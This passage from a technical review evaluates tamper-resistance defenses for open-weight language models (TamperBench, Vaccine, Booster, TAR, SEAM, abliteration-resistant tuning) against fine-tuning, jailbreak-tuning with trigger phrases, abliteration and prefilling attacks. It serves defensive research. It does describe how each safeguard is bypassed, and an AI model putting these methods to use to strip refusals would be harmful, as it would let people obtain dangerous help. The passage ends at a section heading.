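They used nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful answers, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one optimizes embeddings without changing the weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they:

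1. Ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using the results of earlier trials to choose later settings.
2. Discarded every trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value.
3. Kept the remaining trial with the highest average StrongREJECT score.

Testing eight attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials for each combination, takes 6,720 trials. Many papers on defenses try only a few settings, so it is hard to tell whether the defense worked or the attacker chose poor settings. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but tests by other researchers support only several hundred.

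The capability limit makes a large difference for some models. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and maximized harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The testers could check this limit only roughly, because they used just 560 questions to save computation. For a model that scores 45%, the limit is a drop of 4.5 percentage points, and the sampling error of a single score is about 2 points. Some of the chosen attacks may therefore have done slightly more damage than the limit allows.

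TamperBench summarizes each model's worst case by the score of its most successful attack. If $s(x,a)$ is the StrongREJECT score for request $x$ under attack $a$, then

$$\mathrm{SR}_{\max} = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x,a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a s(x,a)\Big]$$

The right side describes an attacker who can choose a different attack for each request. If one attack scored 1 on half of the requests and 0 on the rest, and a second did the reverse, $\mathrm{SR}_{\max}$ would be 0.5. An attacker with both tampered models could still get a harmful answer to every request. The reported worst case is therefore a lower bound on this attacker's success rate.

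### Results across the 21 models

Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74, and those of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. The table shows each malicious fine-tuning attack's average score across all models.

| Attack | Training data | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Harmful answers, framed to set helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
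| Full fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful answers with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful answers in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Harmful answers with a neutral framing | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines a text jailbreak with fine-tuning, so that the model learns to comply when it sees the jailbreak. The competing-objectives version was the most successful attack on 14 of the 21 models tested, but it was only slightly more successful than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, did almost as well. An attacker therefore doesn't need an unusual method or a large computer to break these models.

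The embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but this does not show that the models withstand embedding attacks. The comparison with fine-tuning attacks mostly reflects how thorough each search was. Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack with one fixed setting instead of 40, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. They took the setting from Schwinn and Geisler, whose 100% success rate against circuit breakers depended on sampling 20 replies per request.

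Score differences between undefended models can also be misleading. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, had no consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, the chat versions generally ended up less harmful than the base versions; the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without it. The Llama 3 chat versions tended to end up more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

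Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning either. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials and 64 harmful training examples, LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the corresponding 8-billion-parameter models. TamperBench did not cover the best open models of 2026, which are far larger still.

### Five defended versions of Llama-3

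TamperBench tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the weights each defense's developers released. Three of the defenses were circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT. The fourth, contrastive representation learning (CRL), extends circuit breakers by training the model to place the activations for different harmful prompts close together. The model then has trouble telling harmful requests apart, so it can't answer them in detail. Only the fifth, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training.

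After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests, and the models with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL refused between about 9% and 13%. By this measure, none of the four defenses gave useful resistance to tampering, although all of them train the model either to withstand changes to its activations or to disrupt harmful activations.

CRL is the clearest example of protection at one access level not carrying over to another. Hossain and colleagues first tested their own implementation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%. But under malicious tampering, the released CRL model had the same average score as the undefended model (0.85) and nearly the same worst-case score (0.87 compared with 0.88). The comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different base models. CRL's developers designed it for input and embedding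 attacks, so its failure against fine-tuning doesn't contradict their aims.

CRL did help against fine-tuning on harmless data, where the average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This is some evidence that robustness partly transfers. The defense would be useful to a developer who customizes a model in good faith, but it provides no protection against anyone who fine-tunes on harmful data.

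CRL did better in an earlier version of TamperBench, where the CRL model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 15% for the undefended model. A plausible reason for the change is that the current attacks train on 1,350 harmful examples, whereas the attack by Che and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues adapted used 64. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best LoRA scores rose from around 0.63 to around 0.7 when the number of examples increased from 64 to 3,000. If the additional data explains the change, CRL made the attack require more examples but did not prevent it.

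TAR did better: its model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, and its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would give about 10%, since the questions have ten options. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's lower harmfulness may come from the same loss of ability, but probably not all of it, since the model also refused more harmful requests.

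### Vaccine and the drift of activations

Vaccine tries to protect a model against later changes to its weights by training on its activations. Huang and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. Their "hidden embeddings" are the outputs of the model's attention layers, which are activations rather than the input vectors that CAT perturbs.

Researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it on a customer's task with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in. They then reran the original safety examples and measured how far the activations had moved. The more harmful data they used, the farther the activations moved and the worse the model did on the safety examples. They call this shift harmful embedding drift and argue that it causes the loss of refusal, because the shifted activations may no longer represent the request correctly.

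The link between weights and activations is simple for one layer. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$, the new output is

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x = Wx + \epsilon_{\text{drift}}$$

For that input, changing the weights has the same effect on later layers as leaving them alone and adding $\epsilon_{\text{drift}}$ to the output. A model that gave safe answers under every such addition would therefore also withstand fine-tuning of its layers. No useful model can do that for additions of unlimited size, so Vaccine trains against additions up to a limit $\rho$. In lightly adapted notation, its objective is

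$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ a safe answer, and $f_{w,\epsilon}$ the model with weights $w$ when $\epsilon_l$ is added to the output of layer $l$. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that makes the safe answers least likely. The outer minimization then trains the weights so that the model gives those answers despite the perturbation.

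Vaccine solves the inner problem approximately, with a single gradient calculation. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer $l$'s output, the best small perturbation is

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\|(g_1, \dots, g_L)\|}$$

The limit applies to all layers together, so the most sensitive layers get the largest perturbations. In a toy model with two layers, one number per layer, gradients of 3 and 4, and $\rho = 2$, the perturbations would be 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step needs two passes through the model, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. On Llama-2-7B, each step took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training.

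The method resembles untargeted LAT, but its purpose is to prepare the model for drift that some later fine-tuning might cause.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 examples from a movie-review classification task, replacing some with harmful examples. The table shows how often a moderation model flagged the fine-tuned model's replies to 500 malicious instructions as unsafe.

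| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.2 points |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 7.6 points |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 points |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 3.4 points |

Vaccine kept the unsafe rate roughly steady up to 50 harmful examples, began to fail at 100 and lost most of its advantage at 200. With 500 test instructions, the remaining difference at 200 could easily be due to chance. The protection also weakened as the dataset grew, even when the harmful share stayed at 5%. With 2,500 examples, the unsafe rate was 55.4% with Vaccine and 61.4% with ordinary refusal training.

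Even before the customer's fine-tuning, the Vaccine model gave unsafe replies to 43.8% of the test instructions. The experiment therefore shows that Vaccine can help preserve a weak safeguard, but not that it can keep a strong one intact.

The evidence that drift causes the harm is suggestive but incomplete. In the ordinary model, drift began to accelerate after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps and the loss on safety examples rose after about 1,500. Vaccine reduced both the drift and the loss. But any fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior must change some of its activations, so drift could be a result of lost refusal as well as a cause. Arditi and colleagues' results also suggest that the direction of the drift matters. A small movement along the refusal direction might do more damage than a large one in another direction, and $\rho$ limits only the size of the movement.

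Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the unsafe rate from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also lowered accuracy on the customer's task from 94.4% to 89.0%. A larger $\rho$ can delay the attack but not rule it out, because an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the drift exceeds whatever limit the developer chose.

### Booster's simulated weight update

Booster simulates the attack on the weights directly. During safety training, it estimates how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would improve the model's performance on harmful answers, and penalizes that improvement. In symbols, it minimizes

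$$f(w) + \lambda\Big[h(w) - h\Big(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the loss on safe answers, $h$ the loss on harmful answers, $\alpha$ the size of the simulated step and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If the harmful loss is 3.0 before the step and 2.6 after it, the penalty is $0.4\lambda$. Training should then lead to weights from which the first step of an attack accomplishes little.

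For small steps, Vaccine and Booster both in effect penalize the size of a gradient. Vaccine's perturbation raises the safe loss by about $\rho$ times the size of that loss's gradient with respect to the activations, so training favors models whose safe answers are insensitive to activation changes. Booster's penalty is about $\lambda\alpha$ times the size of the harmful loss's gradient with respect to the weights, so training favors models that are slow to learn harmful answers.

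Booster is closer to the real threat because it simulates a step along the gradient of the harmful loss, which an attacker also follows when fine-tuning the model. But it simulates only one step. The harmful loss can be almost flat at the starting point and steep a little farther away, and an attacker who takes hundreds of steps can reach the steep region.

### What independent tests find

Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven defenses, applied each with its recommended settings to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and attacked all 21 resulting models with the same protocol. They tested T-Vaccine but not its predecessor, Vaccine. T-Vaccine perturbs only the layers most relevant to safety, so it needs less memory than Vaccine.

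They also checked each implementation separately, usually with milder attacks. The results for five of the defenses depended heavily on the attack. Scores from 0 to 1 are StrongREJECT scores.

| Defense | Separate check | Malicious attacks in TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Llama-2-7B, LoRA attack: 0.18 → 0.03 | Average within 0.04 of undefended on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B, 10% harmful data: 7% unsafe replies | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, with severe capability loss |
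| CRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG: 15% → 5% | Average within 0.04 of undefended on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA attack: 0.58 → 0.37 | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, with severe capability loss |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five attacks from its original paper: 0.760 → 0.717 | Average 0.85 → 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |

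CTRL rewrites a model's training data to be more predictable to a language model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. The remaining two defenses are RSN-Tune, which trains only neurons linked to safety, and SDD, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Both scored within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

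In the T-Vaccine check, the model gave fewer unsafe replies than the 14.97% its developers had reported, so a faulty implementation probably does not explain why T-Vaccine failed under stronger attacks. The testers found no benefit from RSN-Tune in their own check, however, even with the original code.

SDD's failure shows why the capability limit matters. Its developers intended harmful fine-tuning to also damage the model's general abilities, leaving an attacker with a useless model. In a separate check, the testers saw this damage after fine-tuning on 50 or 100 examples. But an attacker can try many settings and discard the ones that ruin the model. After 40 trials, the testers had found some that left it both capable and harmful.

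On the two Llama models, T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is worse than guessing. CTRL's scores fell because the model repeated an example answer from the prompt instead of answering the question. Fine-tuning on the same harmless data without CTRL's rewriting caused a similar drop. The low scores therefore don't mean that these models had lost all their knowledge, and after an attack the models could still write detailed harmful answers.

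### When the provider runs the fine-tuning

Vaccine assumes a weaker attacker than TamperBench does, a customer who fine-tunes the model through the provider. Researchers have evaded data screening with training examples that looked acceptable, but the provider can also limit the number of training steps, change the training method, test the fine-tuned model and keep its filters around it.

Huang and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier training. When EWC was used without Vaccine, the unsafe rate stayed at 50.6% however much harmful data the customer included, up to 20%. But accuracy on the customer's task fell from 88.6% with clean data to 80.6%, compared with about 94% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of math problems, accuracy was 5.8% with EWC and 23.4% without it.

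A moderate EWC penalty worked better in combination with Vaccine. With 10% harmful data, it lowered the unsafe rate from 48.2% to 44.6% and reduced accuracy only from 93.8% to 92.2%. A much stronger penalty lowered the unsafe rate to 43.0% but cut accuracy to 54.4%, so customers would get a model that had barely learned their task.

Testing the finished model for safety is useful because a model can become less safe while still performing its task well. As the share of harmful data in the movie-review experiment rose from 0% to 20%, the ordinary model's accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 94.8%, while its unsafe rate rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. A provider that checked only the customer's task would have missed this increase. A safety test can catch it, but only for the kinds of prompts the test includes. For example, a model that learned to comply only when a request contains a trigger phrase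 could pass a test made up of harmful questions without that phrase.

Defenses built into the original weights are more promising in this setting. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster against a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They first tuned Booster's settings against this attack, then searched for the best attack on the defended model. The tuned Booster lowered the post-attack harmfulness score by 0.49 on Qwen3-8B, to 0.07, but by only 0.15 on Llama-3-8B, to 0.41. A simplified version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

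When the testers lifted these restrictions, the full LoRA attack reached at least 0.82 against every version of both defenses, tuned or not. Booster might therefore give real protection, at least on some models, to a provider that can limit training steps and harmful data, as long as customers can't get around the limits by submitting repeated jobs. Tuning also reduced the drop in MMLU-Pro score that Booster caused on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 14 points to 8.

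## Whether tamper-resistant models withstand attacks without fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning by an attacker who has the model's weights. That attacker can also edit the weights directly, prefill the model's reply or use a jailbreak prompt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

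### How TAR simulates an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, whereas TAR simulates 64. It then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would be safer. In lightly adapted notation, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

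where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss preserves the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text.

TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as a constant, because computing the exact gradient through 64 steps would take too much memory and time. Suppose an attack would lower one weight from 2.0 to 1.4. TAR calculates which way the weight should move from 1.4 to make the attacked model safer, then moves the original weight of 2.0 in that direction.

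Tamirisa and colleagues built one version to withhold hazardous knowledge and another to preserve refusals. For the knowledge version, they first tried to make hazardous text unlikely after the attack. This made the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later. An objective that rewards uncertain predictions throughout the attack worked better. The refusal version uses DPO to favor refusals over harmful answers in the attacked model.

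Their threat model allows any change to the weights within a limited compute budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps, but they tested only fine-tuning and left jailbreaks out of scope.

The knowledge version of TAR did well in these tests. On WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous subjects, undefended Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models with four other defenses ended up between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated MMLU questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

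The refusal version was less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues measured success rates on a fixed set of HarmBench jailbreaks, before and after five fine-tuning attacks:

| Model | Jailbreaks before fine-tuning | Jailbreaks after fine-tuning, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

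TAR made the model somewhat harder to break by fine-tuning but doubled the success rate of jailbreaks that need no fine-tuning. The ranking of these three models by attack success rate reverses after fine-tuning, so neither column would help a developer predict the other. Tamirisa and colleagues write that they did not prioritize the rate before fine-tuning, and suggest combining TAR with a defense such as circuit breakers.

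### How SEAM makes fine-tuning backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM to let an attacker fine-tune the model but make the result useless. SDD had a similar aim, and TamperBench found fine-tuning settings that avoided the damage. SEAM tries to make the damage unavoidable by linking the gradients of harmful and harmless data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}} = -\log \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta \cos\big(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

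Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's loss on harmful answers and $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is its loss on refusals. $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{benign}}$ are the gradients of its losses on harmful and harmless data. The last term is lowest when these gradients point in opposite directions, in which case a step that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. For example, if both gradients have length 2 and point in exactly opposite directions, a step of size 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by the same amount.

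The first term makes harmful answers unlikely to begin with, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, which do more damage to the model's general ability. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, fine-tuning attacks no longer reduced it, which supports their explanation of how the defense works.

They assumed an attacker who has full access to the weights but uses it only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates and averaged the results over 20 runs. Both scores below range from 0 to 100.

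| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest learning rate | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Highest learning rate | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

An attacker might try to avoid the damage by mixing harmful examples into ordinary data. When 20% of the data was harmful, SEAM's general ability score stayed at 50.8, but its harmfulness score reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues did not test stronger attempts to preserve the model's abilities, which they leave to future work.

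SEAM's objective gives no reason to expect protection against attacks without fine-tuning. Following the harmful gradient damages the model, but abliteration doesn't use gradients and prefilling doesn't change the weights.

### The durability re-evaluation

TAR's knowledge version resisted fine-tuning less well when other researchers repeated the tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first version December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested it along with RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. They used the released models and stayed within the original threat models.

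Changing the random order of the training data was enough to break both TAR and RepNoise. The original TAR paper reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%. For RepNoise, the most harmful of five runs at each of two learning rates produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one.

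They also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. Its gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which seemed to disrupt the attack. Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and lowering it later largely avoided the problem, and this attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. LoRA also defeated TAR, as the original paper had reported, but only two of the 28 attacks in that paper's average used it.

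Attackers could also extract knowledge from the first released TAR model through text alone, without changing its weights. Its accuracy on the biology questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing when evaluators compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama-3's standard chat format and read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

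Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an updated version of their paper, attributing the text-level weakness to hazardous material they had found in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, the chat format no longer raised its accuracy. Qi and colleagues confirmed this but found that the new model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

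The response also reported a software error that caused testing to use only data orders that had also been used in training. With the error fixed, results varied at 1,000 fine-tuning steps but were consistent up to 500 in nearly all attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the earlier version. The narrower claim is better supported, but an attacker can continue past 500 steps.

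### Abliteration and prefilling

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against attacks without fine-tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own versions of both defenses, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their version of TAR simulated 4 to 16 attack steps instead of 64, so the results may understate what the full method can do.

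For abliteration, they calculated a refusal direction at each layer and edited the weights of one layer at a time. They tried three strengths, from removing the component along that direction to reversing it. Abliteration can also be applied to activations, so the test is also relevant to activation-level robustness. For prefilling, they began the model's response to every request with the same generic opening.

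These are the attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests:

| Requests | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
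| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often when nobody attacked it but gave little protection against abliteration. Abliteration didn't trigger the self-destruction either. After Kuo and colleagues applied a single abliteration edit, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

TAR resisted abliteration better, though it had lost more ability. Its MMLU score was 47.4% before abliteration, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its lower attack success rates may reflect worse answers. Its resistance varied by model family. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, abliteration succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests with TAR and 93% without it.

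Prefilling had a modest effect on the 8-billion-parameter models but a much larger one against SEAM on a small Qwen model, where it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which reports the same two attacks on the same three benchmarks, concludes that current defenses have not moved beyond "shallow alignment". That term usually describes refusal that depends on the first few tokens of a reply. The results on the larger models only weakly support this conclusion, because if their defenses were shallow in this sense, replacing those tokens should have worked more often. A prefill tailored to each request might have worked better.

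### Ninety-six attempts per request

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as broken if any of 96 edits (32 layers at three strengths each) worked. This is a reasonable measure of the worst case because someone with the weights can make 96 edited copies and use a judge model to pick out the harmful answers. But it exaggerates the effect of any one edit, and the unedited model in the "no attack" column doesn't get 96 chances to fail.

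Against TAR on BeaverTails, the average edit succeeded on 5% of requests, and at least one of the 96 edits succeeded on 26%. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of success on each request, at least one would have succeeded on more than 99% of them. The edits therefore tended to fail on the same requests.

Kuo and colleagues also tested attackers who make fewer attempts. Some chose edits at random, while others chose the ones that had worked best on a separate set of requests.

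| Defense | Requests | One random edit | One chosen edit | Five chosen edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| | AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| | HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 90% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| | AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 47% | 68% |
| | HarmBench | 30% | 40% | 56% | 77% |

The result for SEAM doesn't depend on the large number of attempts, because five well-chosen edits did nearly as well as 96. The number of attempts matters much more for TAR, where one chosen edit raised the success rate on BeaverTails by only one point over no attack.

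The paper's main results put the success rate of abliteration against TAR on HarmBench at 33%, but two other tables put it at 77%. If the results for smaller budgets are right, 33% can't be the best of 96 edits, because 20 random edits already reached 66% and further attempts can't lower the rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 77% fits the other evidence better. If that figure is correct, TAR's resistance on HarmBench was much weaker than the main results suggest.

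The mismatch on AdvBench is smaller, with TAR's rate given as both 62% and 68%. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails with a different judge, TAR's rate was 83% instead of 26%. The tests show that abliteration can break TAR, but they don't establish how often.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's approach to a different attack. During training, ART finds the layer where abliteration makes harmful answers most likely, edits a copy of the model at that layer, and uses the copy to update the original weights. The loss is approximately

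$$-\gamma_{\text{ar}} \log \ell_{\text{harm}}(\tilde\theta) + \gamma_{\text{retain}}\, \ell_{\text{benign}}(\theta)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the abliterated weights. The first term makes harmful answers unlikely after abliteration, and the second preserves ordinary answers. As in TAR, the training calculates the safety gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. ReFAT also trains with the refusal direction removed, but it teaches the model to refuse, while ART directly lowers the probability of harmful answers.

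On the small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Prefilling's success rate also fell from 20% to 5% with ART alone, even though ART doesn't train against prefilling. The model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

The experiment with the different judge compared abliteration with fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning data contained 10% harmful examples.

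| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

In this experiment, SEAM barely reduced the success of fine-tuning attacks, so it had little robustness that could transfer. Its failure against abliteration is therefore poor evidence about whether robustness transfers. The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results may come from the different model, training data or judge.

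TAR and Vaccine gave real protection against fine-tuning and similar or less protection against abliteration, which suggests that robustness partly transfers between the two attacks. ART gave the most protection against abliteration but none against fine-tuning, so a developer concerned about both attacks has to train and test against both.

These gains may also shrink under an adaptive attack. Kuo and colleagues tested ART with directions calculated from average activations, the same kind ART uses in training. An attack using a direction found by searching the finished model might work better, as it did against Coalson and Hong's fail-closed version of Llama-3.

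### Knowledge the model never learned

TAR, SEAM and ART start from a model that already has harmful knowledge, and they may leave it in the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest checking this by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data, which should not bring back information the model has truly lost. TAR's biology model failed the check, because training on the material it was supposed to retain largely restored its hazardous knowledge. RepNoise also failed, after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples.

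*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models that were never taught the information. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times the resistance of existing defenses added after pretraining. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

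Robustness from filtering training data is more likely to extend to attacks on activations and text. Abliteration can stop a model from refusing and prefilling can start its answer, but neither supplies facts the model never learned. A filtered model might comply with a hazardous request and still give a useless answer.

However, an attacker can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A text-level attacker who already has the right document may therefore get help that extensive fine-tuning did not provide. The fine-tuning result shows that the knowledge is hard to put back into the weights, but it does not show that the model is unable to reason about it.

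Cost may not be much of a barrier to the fine-tuning attack either. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. Each step would cost more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot add it to an existing model as they can with TAR or SEAM. It suits subjects such as biological weapons, where the main obstacle for an attacker is a lack of specialist knowledge. It would do much less against requests for threatening messages or scam emails, which a model can write using ordinary knowledge of language and people.

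## Whether attacks at one level predict vulnerability at another

Test results at two access levels can be correlated even when robustness does not transfer between them. If models that resist pruning also tend to resist typed jailbreaks, a developer could use a quick test of the weights to estimate how well a model will resist prompts nobody has written yet. Che and colleagues looked for such correlations by testing many models against many attacks. They compare the idea to structural engineering, where a building must withstand several times its expected load.

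### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved a copy at eight evenly spaced points during each method's training, which gave 64 models, and added the public release of TAR as the 65th. They then ran 11 attacks on each one:

- The five input attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a variant of PAIR and one handwritten prompt.
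- The six tampering attacks were perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations at one layer, pruning (deleting the 15% of weights that matter least), LoRA fine-tuning on unrelated text, and LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

Every attack had to work on all questions at once, because an attack tailored to a single question might force the right answer without recovering any knowledge. An attack succeeded if it raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. None of the unlearning methods involved training against the input attacks, so those attacks could stand in for ones a developer had not foreseen.

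To compare the methods, the researchers calculated an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{\text{hazardous accuracy lost} - \text{general ability lost}}{\text{original hazardous accuracy} - \text{accuracy from guessing}}$$

MT-Bench makes up half of the general ability measure, and two multiple-choice tests make up the rest. A score of 1 means the model has lost all the knowledge it was meant to lose and nothing else.

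### Models that look alike until someone changes the weights

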